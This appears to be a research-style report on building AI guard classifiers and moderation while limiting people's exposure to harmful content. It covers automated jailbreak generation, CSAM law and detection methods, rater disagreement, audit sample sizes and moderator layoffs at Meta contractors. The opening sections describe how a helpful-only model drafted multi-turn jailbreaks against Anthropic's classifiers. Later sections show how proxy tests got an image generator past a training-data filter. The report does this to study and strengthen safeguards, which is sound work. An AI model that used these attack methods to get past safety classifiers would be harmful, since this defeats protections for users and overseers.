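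For Anthropic's prototype classifiers, Sharma and colleagues gave a helpful-only model descriptions of known jailbreaks and had it outline a long conversation, then fill in each stage. Other models judged whether the target had refused and whether its response was harmful. Many attacks passed this check without getting an answer to the original question. Training on these loosely relevant attacks made the classifiers perform worse on automated tests, and training on all the attacks that passed also made them refuse too many harmless requests.

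For example, the attacker might disguise the haircut request so heavily that the chatbot replies with a few remarks about hairstyles in old comedies. If the judge wrongly counts this reply as a successful attack, the school's guard model learns to classify talk about comedy as harmful.

Anthropic addressed this by having a helpful-only model answer the original question directly, and keeping an attack only if the target's response contained enough of the same information. The researchers also added a nearly equal number of hard negatives, harmless questions about the same dangerous subjects. When the researchers used them, the attacks and hard negatives together generally made up less than 2 percent of the training data, and training relied far more on the examples written from the constitution.

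The filter would be harder to build for abuse. A correct answer to a chemistry question has content that a model can detect, but two equally cruel jokes about Sam may have nothing in common.

### The case for keeping people

*Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Suh and colleagues, 2025) argues that automation should support red teamers instead of replacing them. It gives three reasons, drawing largely on what happened when social media companies automated content moderation.

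Automated red teaming adapts poorly to new kinds of harm. It can apply known attacks widely, but some harms depend on local customs and politics. Moderation software has a similar limit, and has removed pictures of women breastfeeding and failed to detect hate speech during the crisis in Myanmar. Even Nvidia's automated attacker needs someone to notice a new kind of harm and write down the goal.

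Red teamers build expertise through practice, so if machines make all the routine attacks, newcomers may never learn enough to devise difficult ones or to notice when the machine has missed something. Zhang, Suh and colleagues suggest using automation to train people, for example with material that becomes more severe in stages. They also want red teamers to keep control over their work. When companies automated moderation to save money, the remaining moderators had to work faster without more support, and false alarms added to their workload.

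These arguments come from a related job, and the paper does not compare red teams with and without automation. But practitioners seem to share some of the doubts. *Organization Matters* (2025) reports on interviews with 15 red teamers. Eleven had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the ones available, which participants said did not fit their practical needs.

The opposing argument is that inventing abuse all day distresses people and much of the work is repetitive, so machines should do as much of it as they can. Zhang, Suh and colleagues accept part of this. They propose that an expert write one attack and a model generate the variations, or that software flag the obvious violations and leave the subtle ones to people. In the school's case, a teacher might explain one new insult and have a model write the other 500 versions.

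The two sides therefore agree about repetition. Distressing work is harder to divide between people and models, because the tasks that most need a person, such as reading extremists' blogs for new slang, can be among the most distressing. A model could reduce the hours these tasks take, but the remaining hours might be more disturbing on average.

### Who reads the transcripts

A successful attack produces a transcript containing the harmful response, which somebody may have to read. Perez and colleagues warn that an inaccurate classifier may be useful only for finding candidates, which other classifiers or people then have to confirm. Sharma and colleagues manually reviewed some responses that their grading system had marked as harmful, found them harmless, and so split the grading into separate steps. *RedTWIZ* (2025) describes a tournament among automated attackers in which software confirmed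 most of the successes and human annotators also judged some. Against one target, the human judges awarded no points, so the result depended entirely on the software.

Automation can increase the amount of harmful content there is to read. Tava's three attackers wrote 110,592 attacks in training, of which about 28,000 succeeded. One person would need more than 900 hours to read the successful ones at two minutes each, the fastest pace that Sama's workers described. Almost everything in such a set is there because a judge called it harmful, whereas most of what a moderator sees in ordinary traffic is harmless. Readers may feel less guilt because they did not invent the attacks, but they are still exposed to the content.

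Tava avoided this by keeping the attacks and answers private and analyzing only numerical summaries. That protects people, but no one could tell from the numbers alone whether a judge had counted harmless answers as successes.

As a compromise, the developer could read a random 1 percent of those successes, which would be 280 transcripts, or about nine hours of reading. If 10 percent of the sample were harmless, the developer could estimate the judge's error to within about four percentage points. But a kind of attack that made up one in 1,000 successes would have a 76 percent chance of not appearing in the sample.

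Grouping the transcripts first would help with this. Perez and colleagues used software to sort the questions that drew offensive replies into 100 clusters with similar wording. Reading three from each cluster would take only slightly longer than reading the random sample, and reviewers would see any unusual attack that had its own cluster, though they could still miss one that the software had grouped with more common attacks. For images, Zhang, Suh and colleagues suggest showing reviewers an artistic rendering instead of a realistic picture, provided they can still recognize what is harmful. Threats and insults are harder to soften this way because the reviewer usually has to judge the words themselves.

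## Child sexual abuse material and the legal limits on synthetic data

For most kinds of harmful content, a developer can spare people exposure by having a model write the examples. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is different because the examples are illegal. Almost nobody may legally possess real images, and in many countries generating artificial ones is also a crime, so a developer can neither collect nor synthesize training images. Red teaming has the same problem because a successful attack on an image generator creates an illegal image, even if software ran the attack and nobody looked at the result.

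### The law in late 2026

In the United Kingdom, creating, possessing or distributing child sexual abuse images is illegal whether or not AI produced them, according to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. A government press release, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), acknowledged that the risk of prosecution kept developers from safety-testing their own models. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF, 2025), a British hotline for reporting such images, explained that testers could commit an offense even by creating an image inadvertently.

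The government's remedy became law with Royal Assent on April 29, 2026. Sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), in force since June 29, allow a minister to write regulations that give authorized testers a defense. The government has said that it could authorize AI developers and charities such as the IWF. It does not appear to have issued the regulations by early December, and until it does, testers have no more protection than before.

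The defense will also be narrower than a classifier developer might want. The Act defines testing as finding out whether a technology has been adapted, or could be used, to create prohibited material. A company could check its own image generator, but the definition does not seem to cover generating thousands of images to train a guard model. The Act also makes it an offense to make or possess a tool designed or adapted to generate these images, with a maximum sentence of five years. That offense was not yet in force in August. Once it is, a company that built the equivalent of a helpful-only model for this purpose could be breaking the law before it generated any images.

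Some text raises the same problem, because British law already forbids possessing a guide to abusing children. The testing defense can extend to that offense. Hanson (2025) explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that the government had widened its original proposal to include tests of whether a model gives advice on grooming.

US law is less settled. In August 2026, the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in *United States v. Anderegg* on the case of Steven Anderegg, whom prosecutors had charged with producing, distributing and possessing AI-generated images. The court explained that the Supreme Court held in 1969 that people may possess obscene material in their own homes. In 1990, the Supreme Court allowed states to ban possession of sexual images of real children, even at home. In 2002, it rejected the government's arguments for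 banning virtual images.

The appeals court concluded that the First Amendment's free speech protection covers AI-generated images that depict no real person and never leave the owner's home. In *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive In Britain*, Gullon-Scott (2026) notes that the judge seemed uneasy with this result and invited the Supreme Court to reconsider its precedents. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must in the Age of GenAI*, also wants the Court to clarify the law. For now, the decision binds federal courts in only three Midwestern states.

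The ruling does little to protect a company's safety testers. The appeal concerned only the possession charge, and the trial court had already refused to dismiss the others. A tester whose attack succeeds has arguably produced an image, and has done so on an employer's computer rather than at home. Sending the image to a colleague for review might count as distribution, and the tester could not be sure that it didn't resemble a real child. Prosecutors may have little interest in such a case, but a company running these tests would be relying on them not to bring charges.

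A 2011 European Union directive required member states to criminalize producing and possessing this material, including realistic images of children who do not exist. Member states could exempt such images if someone made and kept them purely for private use, but that exception would hardly cover a company's training set. In 2024, the European Commission proposed a revised directive that explicitly covered AI-generated material. The IWF (2026) was still urging the EU to act after finding more AI-generated images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

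### Fingerprints of known images

A company can search for known images without keeping copies of them. An authorized body, such as a hotline or a police force, converts each confirmed image into a hash, a string of characters that works like a fingerprint. The company's software calculates a hash for every upload and checks for a match. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, one of the most widely used systems, also matches similar images, although it can miss heavily altered copies.

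This method greatly reduces exposure, because one person's judgment of a file can apply to every later copy. British border officers can check a phone against a police database of millions of files in about 15 seconds. If the software finds a match, it alerts the officer without showing the image.

But matching cannot find an image that nobody has identified yet. According to the British factsheet, the border scan would miss newly made material if the phone held nothing already in the database. Generative AI makes this weakness worse, since every generated image is new. Martin (2026), in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*, reports that Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, will require large platforms to detect previously unseen images in content that users share publicly, starting in February 2027 if Parliament approves the rules. Platforms will therefore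 need classifiers trained to detect such images.

### Clues in file names

Developers can train a classifier without the images by using the names of the files and folders that contain them. These names are not themselves illegal to hold. *Metadata-Based Detection of Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Pereira, Dodhia and colleagues, 2020) used about a million file paths from 55,312 storage systems, supplied by Project VIC International, a nonprofit that builds tools against such material. The researchers kept all the paths from each system together when splitting the data into training and test sets, so the classifier could not score well just by recognizing a folder it had seen in training.

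The best classifier found about 94 percent of the files in the target group (recall 0.943), and about 94 percent of the files it flagged belonged to that group (precision 0.938). Recall stayed above 0.80 when the researchers randomly changed a fifth of the characters in each file path. Unlike fingerprint matching, the method can flag new images, and it works equally well for videos and documents.

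Only about 12 percent of the files in the target group carried the label for confirmed abuse material. Most of the rest were in a category for exploitative images and images in which the person's age was hard to judge. The target group also made up 29 percent of the data, a far larger share than on an ordinary service, where precision would therefore be lower.

Pereira and colleagues also tested the classifier on harmless file paths collected from the web. At a strict threshold, it wrongly flagged 0.5 percent of Windows paths and 2 percent of Linux paths. If a service had a million files, 100 of them illegal, even the lower rate would produce about 5,000 false alarms. Somebody would have to check the flagged files, and no more than 2 percent of them would be illegal. The classifier would also miss any illegal file whose name and folders didn't indicate its contents.

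### Separate detectors for age and sexual content

A developer can check the image itself with two detectors, one for children and one for sexually explicit content, and flag only images that trigger both. The developer can train the first on ordinary photographs and the second on legal adult pornography, so neither needs illegal images.

A filter that flags an image only when one detector finds a child and another finds explicit content will miss any image that either detector misses. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation by Text-to-Image Models*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 automatic ways of finding children in captioned pictures. The best found 94 percent. If the explicit-content detector caught 90 percent of explicit images and the two detectors' errors were independent, the pair would catch about 85 percent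 of the illegal images. The real figure could be higher or lower because the errors may not be independent. For example, a picture that is hard for one detector may also be hard for the other.

A detector trained on adult pornography may also learn the wrong features for identifying child sexual abuse material. Gutfeter, Gajewska and Pacut (2024) could test this in *Detecting sexually explicit content in the context of the child sexual abuse materials* because they had access to a classifier's performance on real illegal images. Their classifier did worse when it was trained first on adult pornography and then on the real images than when it was trained on the real images alone. They suggest that the two kinds of material differ substantially. Most developers have no lawful way to measure this distribution gap.

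### Training inside a hotline

Gutfeter and colleagues had this access through NASK-Dyżurnet, a Polish public agency that collects reports of illegal content. Its analysts labeled 19,266 images, 7,688 of them in full detail. The researchers never saw the illegal images. They ran their models on the agency's isolated server and received only combined results, such as the share of images a model classified correctly.

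The best model separated explicit from non-explicit images with 90.17 percent accuracy, compared with 64 percent for always answering "explicit". Many of the non-explicit images were borderline cases, so the test was harder than one with everyday photographs. But the full system would also need to estimate age, and the researchers did not test the two parts together.

Mistakes were difficult to fix because the researchers could not look at the images. They assumed that some labels were wrong but could not find out which. They could inspect errors only on legal pictures, where the model sometimes flagged people eating or rooms with a bed. They then added more ordinary photographs and adult pornography to the training data, which raised accuracy from 89.57 percent to the final 90.17 percent, a gain of about 46 images in the fully labeled set. Adding the pornography alone had lowered accuracy,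 so the ordinary photographs probably caused the gain.

A classifier trained this way learns from real material and can recognize images that no database contains, but it may do badly on images unlike those the hotline receives. For example, only about 3 percent of the people marked in the Polish images were boys, so the model could miss many images of boys with little effect on its overall accuracy. A company adapting the model to its own users' uploads would need the agency's help again, because it could not lawfully build the training set itself.

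### Testing a safeguard on a harmless stand-in

Developers also want to know whether an image generator's safeguards work. In a proxy evaluation, researchers test a safeguard on a harmless concept that resembles the forbidden one in a relevant way. Anthropic did something similar when it chose weapons questions whose answers would not themselves be dangerous.

Creţu and colleagues used this approach to test a safeguard that child protection groups have recommended, removing pictures of children from a generator's training data if the data also includes adult sexual content. Removing only the illegal images is not enough, because models can combine concepts they have learned separately. The researchers used "a child wearing glasses" as their stand-in. They trained generators with and without the filter, tried to get this picture from each, and had people judge the results.

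Creţu and colleagues measured difficulty by the number of attempts needed for a high chance of at least one success. The filter made the stand-in harder to produce, but at most 12 attempts were enough. The filter also made the generators worse at harmless subjects such as playgrounds. The researchers conclude that current filters offer limited protection for models that a company keeps on its own servers and none for models that anyone can download.

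A failed proxy test is more informative than a successful one. The filter is meant to leave the generator unable to depict children, but the test showed that enough pictures got past it for the generator to depict them anyway. That is a good reason to doubt the safeguard for the forbidden concept too. Even if the filter had blocked the stand-in, the forbidden concept might still have been easier to produce, since some combinations may be easier to generate than others. The test also doesn't measure how many attempts an illegal image would take, or how well the filter would work alongside other safeguards, such as a guard model that checks requests.

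Even the result for the stand-in concept depends on what counts as success. The children in the filtered models' pictures looked at least six years older than those in the unfiltered models' pictures. The filter failed if the goal was to stop the generator from depicting any child, but it may have partly succeeded if the concern was young children. Only an authorized tester could check directly whether filtering works for the forbidden concept.

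### Who still looks at the images

Each of these substitutes keeps illegal images away from ordinary developers, but most depend on someone having already viewed them. Analysts confirm an image before its fingerprint enters a database, and the Polish agency's staff labeled the training set that the researchers never saw. Proxy tests avoid the images altogether, but they leave open how a system would behave with actual abuse material.

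Exposure is therefore concentrated among a small number of authorized analysts and investigators rather than eliminated. In 2025, the IWF alone confirmed that 311,610 reports contained or linked to this material, 7 percent more than the year before. A fingerprint can spare analysts from seeing the same image again, but not from seeing new ones. Britain's testing defense could add AI testers to this group, and the government has promised expert advice on protecting the testers' well-being.

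## Which judgments still need people, and how much they must see

A model can write a threat, label it and use it to attack a chatbot. People still have to decide what counts as a threat, and to check whether the model was right. Apart from the authorized analysts who confirm illegal images, they have six judgments left to make:

- what the rules should be
- how to settle cases on which people disagree
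- whether something is a new kind of harm
- what slang or a local reference means
- which labels in the gold test set are correct
- whether to uphold a decision with serious consequences when someone appeals

Better models will help with some of these judgments more than others. Setting rules and deciding disputed cases involve choosing between values, so there may be no correct answer for a model to learn. Recognizing new harms and local slang depends on information a model may not have. Tests and appeals need someone independent of the system that made the decision.

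### Choosing rules and settling disagreements

When Google researchers built a dataset for testing chatbot safety, their questionnaire counted a conversation as unsafe if the chatbot engaged with a controversial political topic. Another company might want its chatbot to discuss politics. A model could apply either rule, but labeled data would not show which one a company should adopt.

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) built the dataset, described in *DICES Dataset*, to measure how much people disagree about safety. In one part of the study, they recruited 123 people of different ages and ethnic backgrounds in the United States, then dropped 19 for careless work. The other 104 each read the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot, and answered 16 questions about each one. A "yes" to any question meant that the rater considered the conversation unsafe. Separately,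 a trust and safety expert labeled each conversation, and a pool of five experts verified the labels.

The experts' label differed from the raters' majority label on 34 percent of the conversations, or about 119. The experts chose "unsafe" and the majority "safe" in 30 percent, and the reverse happened in 4 percent. Ordinary conversations would probably cause less disagreement, because these were all attempts at provocation and the researchers picked about half of them from conversations already labeled unsafe.

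A majority label also hides large minorities. If 45 of the 104 raters call a conversation unsafe, the majority label is "safe." A company that set the threshold at a third of raters would label the same conversation "unsafe." Somebody has to choose that threshold by deciding how much weight a minority's objection should have.

Some of the disagreement is related to race and gender in combination. According to *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023), safety ratings did not clearly vary with either one alone. But Asian women reported fewer risks than Asian men, while White and South Asian women reported more than the men in their groups. Comparing all women with all men could hide these differences because they partly cancel out.

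Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, did a similar study with images. They divided 637 raters into 30 groups by age, gender and ethnicity, and collected about 32 ratings for each of 1,000 AI-generated images and the prompts behind them. Agreement beyond chance was only 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers had chosen images because they divided an earlier panel, so this figure also overstates everyday disagreement.

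The differences between broad groups were modest. A Black rater had a 57 percent chance of giving a higher harm score than a White rater, and a woman had a 55 percent chance of giving a higher score than a man, where 50 percent would mean no difference. Much of the disagreement must therefore be between individuals within each group. But group differences can still change verdicts. The researchers simulated panels of five raters. Of the 450 images concerning bias, South Asian, Latino and Black panels would each have flagged 24 to 28 that panels from outside the group would usually have passed.

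Whether experts or ordinary raters are stricter varies between studies. In Rastogi and colleagues' study, raters trained in a safety policy missed many of the images that the larger group found biased, as did two guard models. This seems to conflict with Aroyo and colleagues' finding that experts were stricter than the crowd, but the studies covered different material and combined the ratings differently. Aroyo and colleagues took a majority vote, while Rastogi and colleagues asked each person how harmful an image was to them and how harmful it would be to others, then used the higher score.

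A model might predict how different groups would rate content, which would reduce the number of people who have to view it. Rastogi and colleagues tried this with a small version of Google's Gemma model. Its scores had almost no correlation with people's ratings (0.02). Telling it which group to represent raised the correlation to 0.23, but also showing it example ratings did not help overall. A larger model could well do better. Even if a model predicted each group's view perfectly, the developer would still have to decide whose view should count.

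### New harms and local language

Software sometimes detects new threats before people do. In March, Meta (2026) announced that AI systems it was testing on Facebook and Instagram had found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. One system also identified a stolen account from the combination of a login from a new place, a changed password and edits to the profile. A person looking at any one of these changes might have seen nothing wrong.

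However, Meta already knew that scams and stolen accounts were harmful and was looking for them. Discovering a harm that no rule describes is harder to automate. AI-generated video may have produced some recent examples. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) mentions an investigation by the news site Futurism, which found that Meta was leaving up AI-generated videos of child abuse even after users had reported them. It is unclear from the article whether software or people rejected those reports, so it is weak evidence about AI moderation, but it does show how a company can learn of a problem from people who have already seen it.

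Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98 percent of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, and can adapt to regional code words, emoji and slang. But employees who spoke to the Guardian in November said, by Harrison Dupré's account, that the systems handle nuance poorly, especially outside English, and remove posts that should stay up.

Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10 percent more violations. Both sides could be right. Suppose people make 10 mistakes per 100 decisions in every language, while AI makes 8 in the large languages, which account for 95 percent of decisions, and 22 in the small ones. Switching to AI would lower the average from 10 to 8.7, or 13 percent, but users of small languages would face more than twice as many mistakes. Meta's March announcement didn't give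 error rates by language, which would be needed to settle the question.

Jarvis and colleagues give two good reasons to expect such a gap. First, some languages build long words out of many parts, and many people mix languages in one sentence or use nonstandard spellings, so each exact form is rare and a model has fewer examples to learn from. Second, they argue that new terms and changing norms do not easily displace the older usage that dominates training data. These are arguments about how models learn, and the researchers did not measure how well models detect abuse in these languages.

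The consequences of mistakes also differ between places. The Association for Progressive Communications, a network of digital rights groups, argues in *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* that weak moderation in the region can let online abuse turn into violence. It cites X as a warning. Researchers found that slurs against gay men rose by 58 percent and slurs against transgender people by 62 percent after Elon Musk took over X and cut its safety staff. But X also reinstated banned accounts and changed its attitude to moderation, so the increase does not show what happens when a company replaces moderators with AI but keeps its rules.

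People may be able to help AI judges without reading every message in a language. Alloula and colleagues found that AI judges were more accurate when given a short explanation of an unfamiliar term. A local speaker could explain a new insult once, and a model could then look for it in millions of messages. The speaker would still have to read enough of the community's posts to learn what the word means there and to notice when its meaning changes.

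### Test labels and appeals

A guard model cannot supply the correct answers for its own test. If it treats a coded insult as harmless, it will also label the insult harmless in the test set, and its mistake will be counted as correct. A second model may well make the same mistake, as AI judges on a panel often do. Meta's 13 percent figure also depends on how the correct answers were chosen, because a person or a system had to decide which decisions were mistakes, and Meta did not explain how this was done in its statement.

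Appeals require more than accurate judgments. Suppose a system mistakes a family photograph for abuse and reports the parent to the police. A person handling the appeal can ask for information missing from the photograph and can be held responsible for the outcome. Meta says people will keep a key role in its highest-risk decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement.

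That promise is only useful if enough people remain to keep it. The employees who spoke to the Guardian said some teams had shrunk to two thirds or half of their former size, and users had more trouble getting mistakes fixed. One said even people who know someone at Meta find it hard to reach anyone who can help with a complicated case.

### How much reading an audit takes

Checking a model's labels requires far less reading than producing them all by hand, as long as the developer wants only one number. Suppose about 5 percent of the labels are wrong, and the developer wants to estimate that share to within one percentage point, with 95 percent confidence. The number of randomly chosen items that people have to check is:

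n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²

Here p is the expected error rate, m is the margin of error, and 1.96 is the standard multiplier for 95 percent confidence. With p = 0.05 and m = 0.01, n is about 1,825 items, or 0.15 percent of the 1.19 million examples used to train Qwen3Guard. A harder category with 20 percent of its labels wrong would need about 6,150 items for the same precision.

A developer may instead want to show that a serious failure is rare. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 items on average has a 95 percent chance of appearing at least once in a random sample of 3,000. If people check that many items and find no failure, they can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000.

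Both numbers apply to a single category in a single language. The overall error rate could be low even if the rate for, say, threats in Albanian is very high, so a developer with 20 categories of harm and 10 languages might want to check each of the 200 combinations. At 1,825 items each, that is 365,000 items. The table shows the reading time at two minutes per item, the fastest pace that Sama's workers described.

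| What the developer wants to know | Items | Hours of reading |
|---|---|---|
| One error rate near 5%, to within 1 point | 1,825 | 61 |
| Whether one failure is rarer than 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100 |
| The error rate for each of 20 categories and each of 10 languages, but not every combination | 36,500 | 1,217 |
| Every combination, to within 2 points | 91,000 | 3,033 |
| Every combination, to within 1 point | 365,000 | 12,167 |
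| The same, with three people checking each item | 1,095,000 | 36,500 |

The third row is a reasonable compromise. The developer spreads 1,825 items per category evenly over the 10 languages, so each item counts toward both a category and a language. But each combination of category and language then has only about 180 items, so a measured error rate of 5 percent would be uncertain by about three percentage points either way. The developer would notice a very high error rate in one combination but could miss a moderately high one.

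Each audit also goes out of date when the developer changes the model or the rules, or when users change their slang. Repeating the full check four times a year would take 1.46 million readings, more than the number of examples in Qwen3Guard's training set. According to the proof that Kohli cites, AI judges that are no more capable than the model under test can reduce this number by at most half.

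How disturbing an audit is depends more on how many harmful messages people see than on how many messages they read. Most of the messages in a sample that a guard model has flagged may be harmful, while almost none will be in a sample it has let through. Auditing the messages it let through is therefore easier to bear, but it also reveals less. Suppose a service carries a million messages, 1,000 of them harmful, and the guard catches 900. People read 3,000 of the messages it let through and find nothing harmful, which is the most likely result. They can conclude that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 of those messages are harmful, but that still allows for almost 1,000 misses, so the guard could be catching fewer than half of the harmful messages. To show that it misses fewer than about 100, they would have to read about 30,000 messages and find none harmful.

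All these calculations also assume that each item has a correct label. In Aroyo and colleagues' study, the experts and the majority of raters disagreed on a third of the conversations. Measuring a model's error on such material to within one point means little until the developer decides whose labels to use.

### Meta and Covalen in 2026

Meta's moderators make judgments similar to those made about chatbot training data, and the company is now handing much of their work to AI. In March, Meta said it would deploy the new systems over the next few years, once they consistently performed better than its current methods, and would rely less on outside vendors. Those vendors include Accenture, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026).

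Meta wants AI to take over repetitive reviews of graphic content, which should spare people some of the worst viewing. It also wants AI to handle areas where offenders keep changing their tactics, such as scams and drug sales. That is more surprising, because people often cite changing tactics as a reason to keep human reviewers. Besides the decisions it reserved for people, Meta said experts would design, train, oversee and evaluate the systems.

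AI seems to be replacing human moderation quickly. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* summarizes a Financial Times report that language models replaced about half of Meta's requests for human moderation in 2025. Meta reportedly planned to raise the share above 90 percent for some kinds of content by the end of 2026, and expected to save billions of dollars a year. Meta disputes that cost is the reason and cites the quality of the results.

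Covalen, an outsourcing company in Dublin, moderates content and provides AI training services for Meta. On April 27, 2026, its managers told staff that 720 jobs were at risk, according to the Irish news site The Journal. Covalen declined to confirm the number to the national broadcaster, RTÉ (*Fears for hundreds of jobs at outsourcing firm Covalen*). The company employs about 2,000 people in Dublin, according to Eurofound's *Covalen, Internal restructuring in Ireland* (2026), so the cuts could affect more than a third of them. An earlier round of job cuts began in November 2025.

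More than 500 of the 720 jobs were in AI annotation, which generally means labeling data for AI systems and checking their output. Others were in moderation, quality analysis and management. People who check the AI were losing their jobs along with moderators, even though a company that automates moderation might need more checkers, at least for a while.

The cuts have several possible explanations. Managers told staff only that "business conditions" had changed. Eurofound, an EU agency that tracks working conditions, links the cuts to Meta's plan to use fewer outside suppliers. The Communications Workers' Union says Meta is cutting jobs and contracts to pay for its spending on AI. Meta may also be moving the checking to its own staff, since it said in March that it would strengthen its internal workforce.

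Some of the work may have moved to other countries. Israel (2026), in *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa*, reports that platforms laying off moderators in Ireland and Spain were turning to AI and also moving part of the work elsewhere. People still see the disturbing material in any work that is moved, so total exposure falls by less than the job losses suggest.

### Making the remaining viewing less harmful

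Employers can change how the material looks, how much of it each person sees, and what support people get. Zhang and colleagues list measures that researchers have explored, including showing images in grayscale, blurring them, hiding faces, muting the sound, and slowing down or speeding up videos. Another is to let workers play Tetris right after viewing something disturbing, on the theory that a visually demanding game interferes with the formation of intrusive memories.

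*Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers* (Karunakaran and Ramakrishan, 2019) describes trials of grayscale and blurred images in a live review operation. Grayscale significantly eased the emotional impact of the work and was simple to introduce, but reviewers found fully blurred content hard to work with.

Giving the reviewer control over the blur seems to solve much of that problem. In *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier* (2020), Das, Dang and Lease had crowdworkers moderate images using six designs. The interactive designs, which let workers reveal what they needed to see, reduced the emotional impact without making the workers slower or less accurate. Both trials measured people's emotional state only around the time of the work, so they do not show whether these protections prevent depression or PTSD in someone who does the job for years.

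Most of these tools were made for images and video, as Zhang and colleagues note, so they do little for people who read threats and abuse. A model could write a neutral summary of each passage, and the reviewer could open the original only when necessary. But if the model doesn't recognize a coded insult, it will probably describe the message as harmless, and the reviewer will have no reason to open it. Summaries are therefore better suited to sorting obvious cases than to finding a model's mistakes, which is the main purpose of an audit.

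The right to decline can also affect accuracy. In Rastogi and colleagues' study, raters first saw only the prompt, then chose whether to view or skip the image. This design is considerate and easy to implement, but if the people most distressed by a certain kind of image are also the most likely to skip it, the remaining ratings will make such images look less harmful than they are. A developer could reduce the problem by recording how often people skip each kind of image and treating frequent skips as a warning.

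Workers also have to be able to decline without penalty. If work on explicit content pays a bonus, as it did at Sama, a worker who needs the money has little choice.

Rotating raters limits how much each person sees. Aroyo and colleagues had every rater read all 350 conversations, which would take nearly 12 hours at the median pace of two minutes each. Rastogi and colleagues gave each rater only about 50 images, and the average session lasted 37 minutes. They paid $22.50 per session, or about $36 an hour, at least 25 times the hourly take-home pay of Sama's junior labelers. When raters judge different items, however, it is harder to tell whether high harm ratings come from strict raters or more harmful items.

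Rotation spreads the viewing among more people without reducing the total. The 12,167 hours needed for the full audit would occupy about 12 people for four hours a day over a working year, or 49 people for one hour a day. The second arrangement causes less harm overall if the fourth hour does more damage than the first, but if each hour does equal damage, it only shares the same harm among more people. The surveys of moderators described earlier do not show which is closer to the truth.

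Clinical care matters most for people whose symptoms persist, but many of them have trouble getting it. Pendse and colleagues point out that moderators often do not work directly for the companies whose platforms they protect, so they may lack benefits that would pay for treatment. Many also sign confidentiality agreements, so they get little recognition for the work, and some come to feel that being able to do it means something is wrong with them. An agreement that clearly lets workers discuss the job with a therapist and with each other would be a cheap improvement.

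OpenAI's guidance calls for mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent for red teamers. Pendse and colleagues look for further ideas in the habits of actors, therapists and conflict photographers, who also have to take on disturbing roles or witness suffering. Those comparisons offer ideas to try, but they don't show that the same habits protect people who attack chatbots all day.

### Workers who have already been harmed

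One objection to automation is that it protects future workers but does nothing for those already harmed, who may now lose their income too. Disputes in 2026 suggest this is a real problem. Covalen's staff went on strike in January over redundancy pay and union recognition, and held another one-day strike in May. Later that month their union organized a protest outside Meta's Dublin headquarters, according to The Journal. The union also wants Meta to drop a six-month "cooling-off" period affecting work at its other vendors, which presumably makes it harder for laid-off workers to use their experience elsewhere.

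In Barcelona, another contractor, Telus, laid off 2,062 people in 2025 after its contract with Meta ended. The main unions agreed to a redundancy package, but a smaller union has asked a court to cancel the layoffs. It claims the layoffs were retaliation against workers for exercising their rights, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026). More than half of those laid off had started legal action over alleged pay discrimination based on language and origin.

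Even a generous redundancy package does not compensate people for injuries they suffered on the job. Moderators with PTSD may need treatment for years, but support often ends when they leave the job. Covalen said in April that all employees still had access to its assistance program, but did not say what would happen to those who left.

The objection is a strong argument for compensating former workers and paying for their treatment, but a weaker one for keeping the jobs as they were, because that would expose more people to the same harm. A company could automate the work and still fund treatment for former staff, including those employed by its contractors. Meta could afford this if the reported savings of billions of dollars a year are roughly right.

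Deciding who qualifies for treatment would be difficult if each person had to prove that the work caused their illness, since employers rarely have records of workers' mental health from before the job. A company could instead offer treatment to anyone who had done the work for a set time, which payroll records would show.
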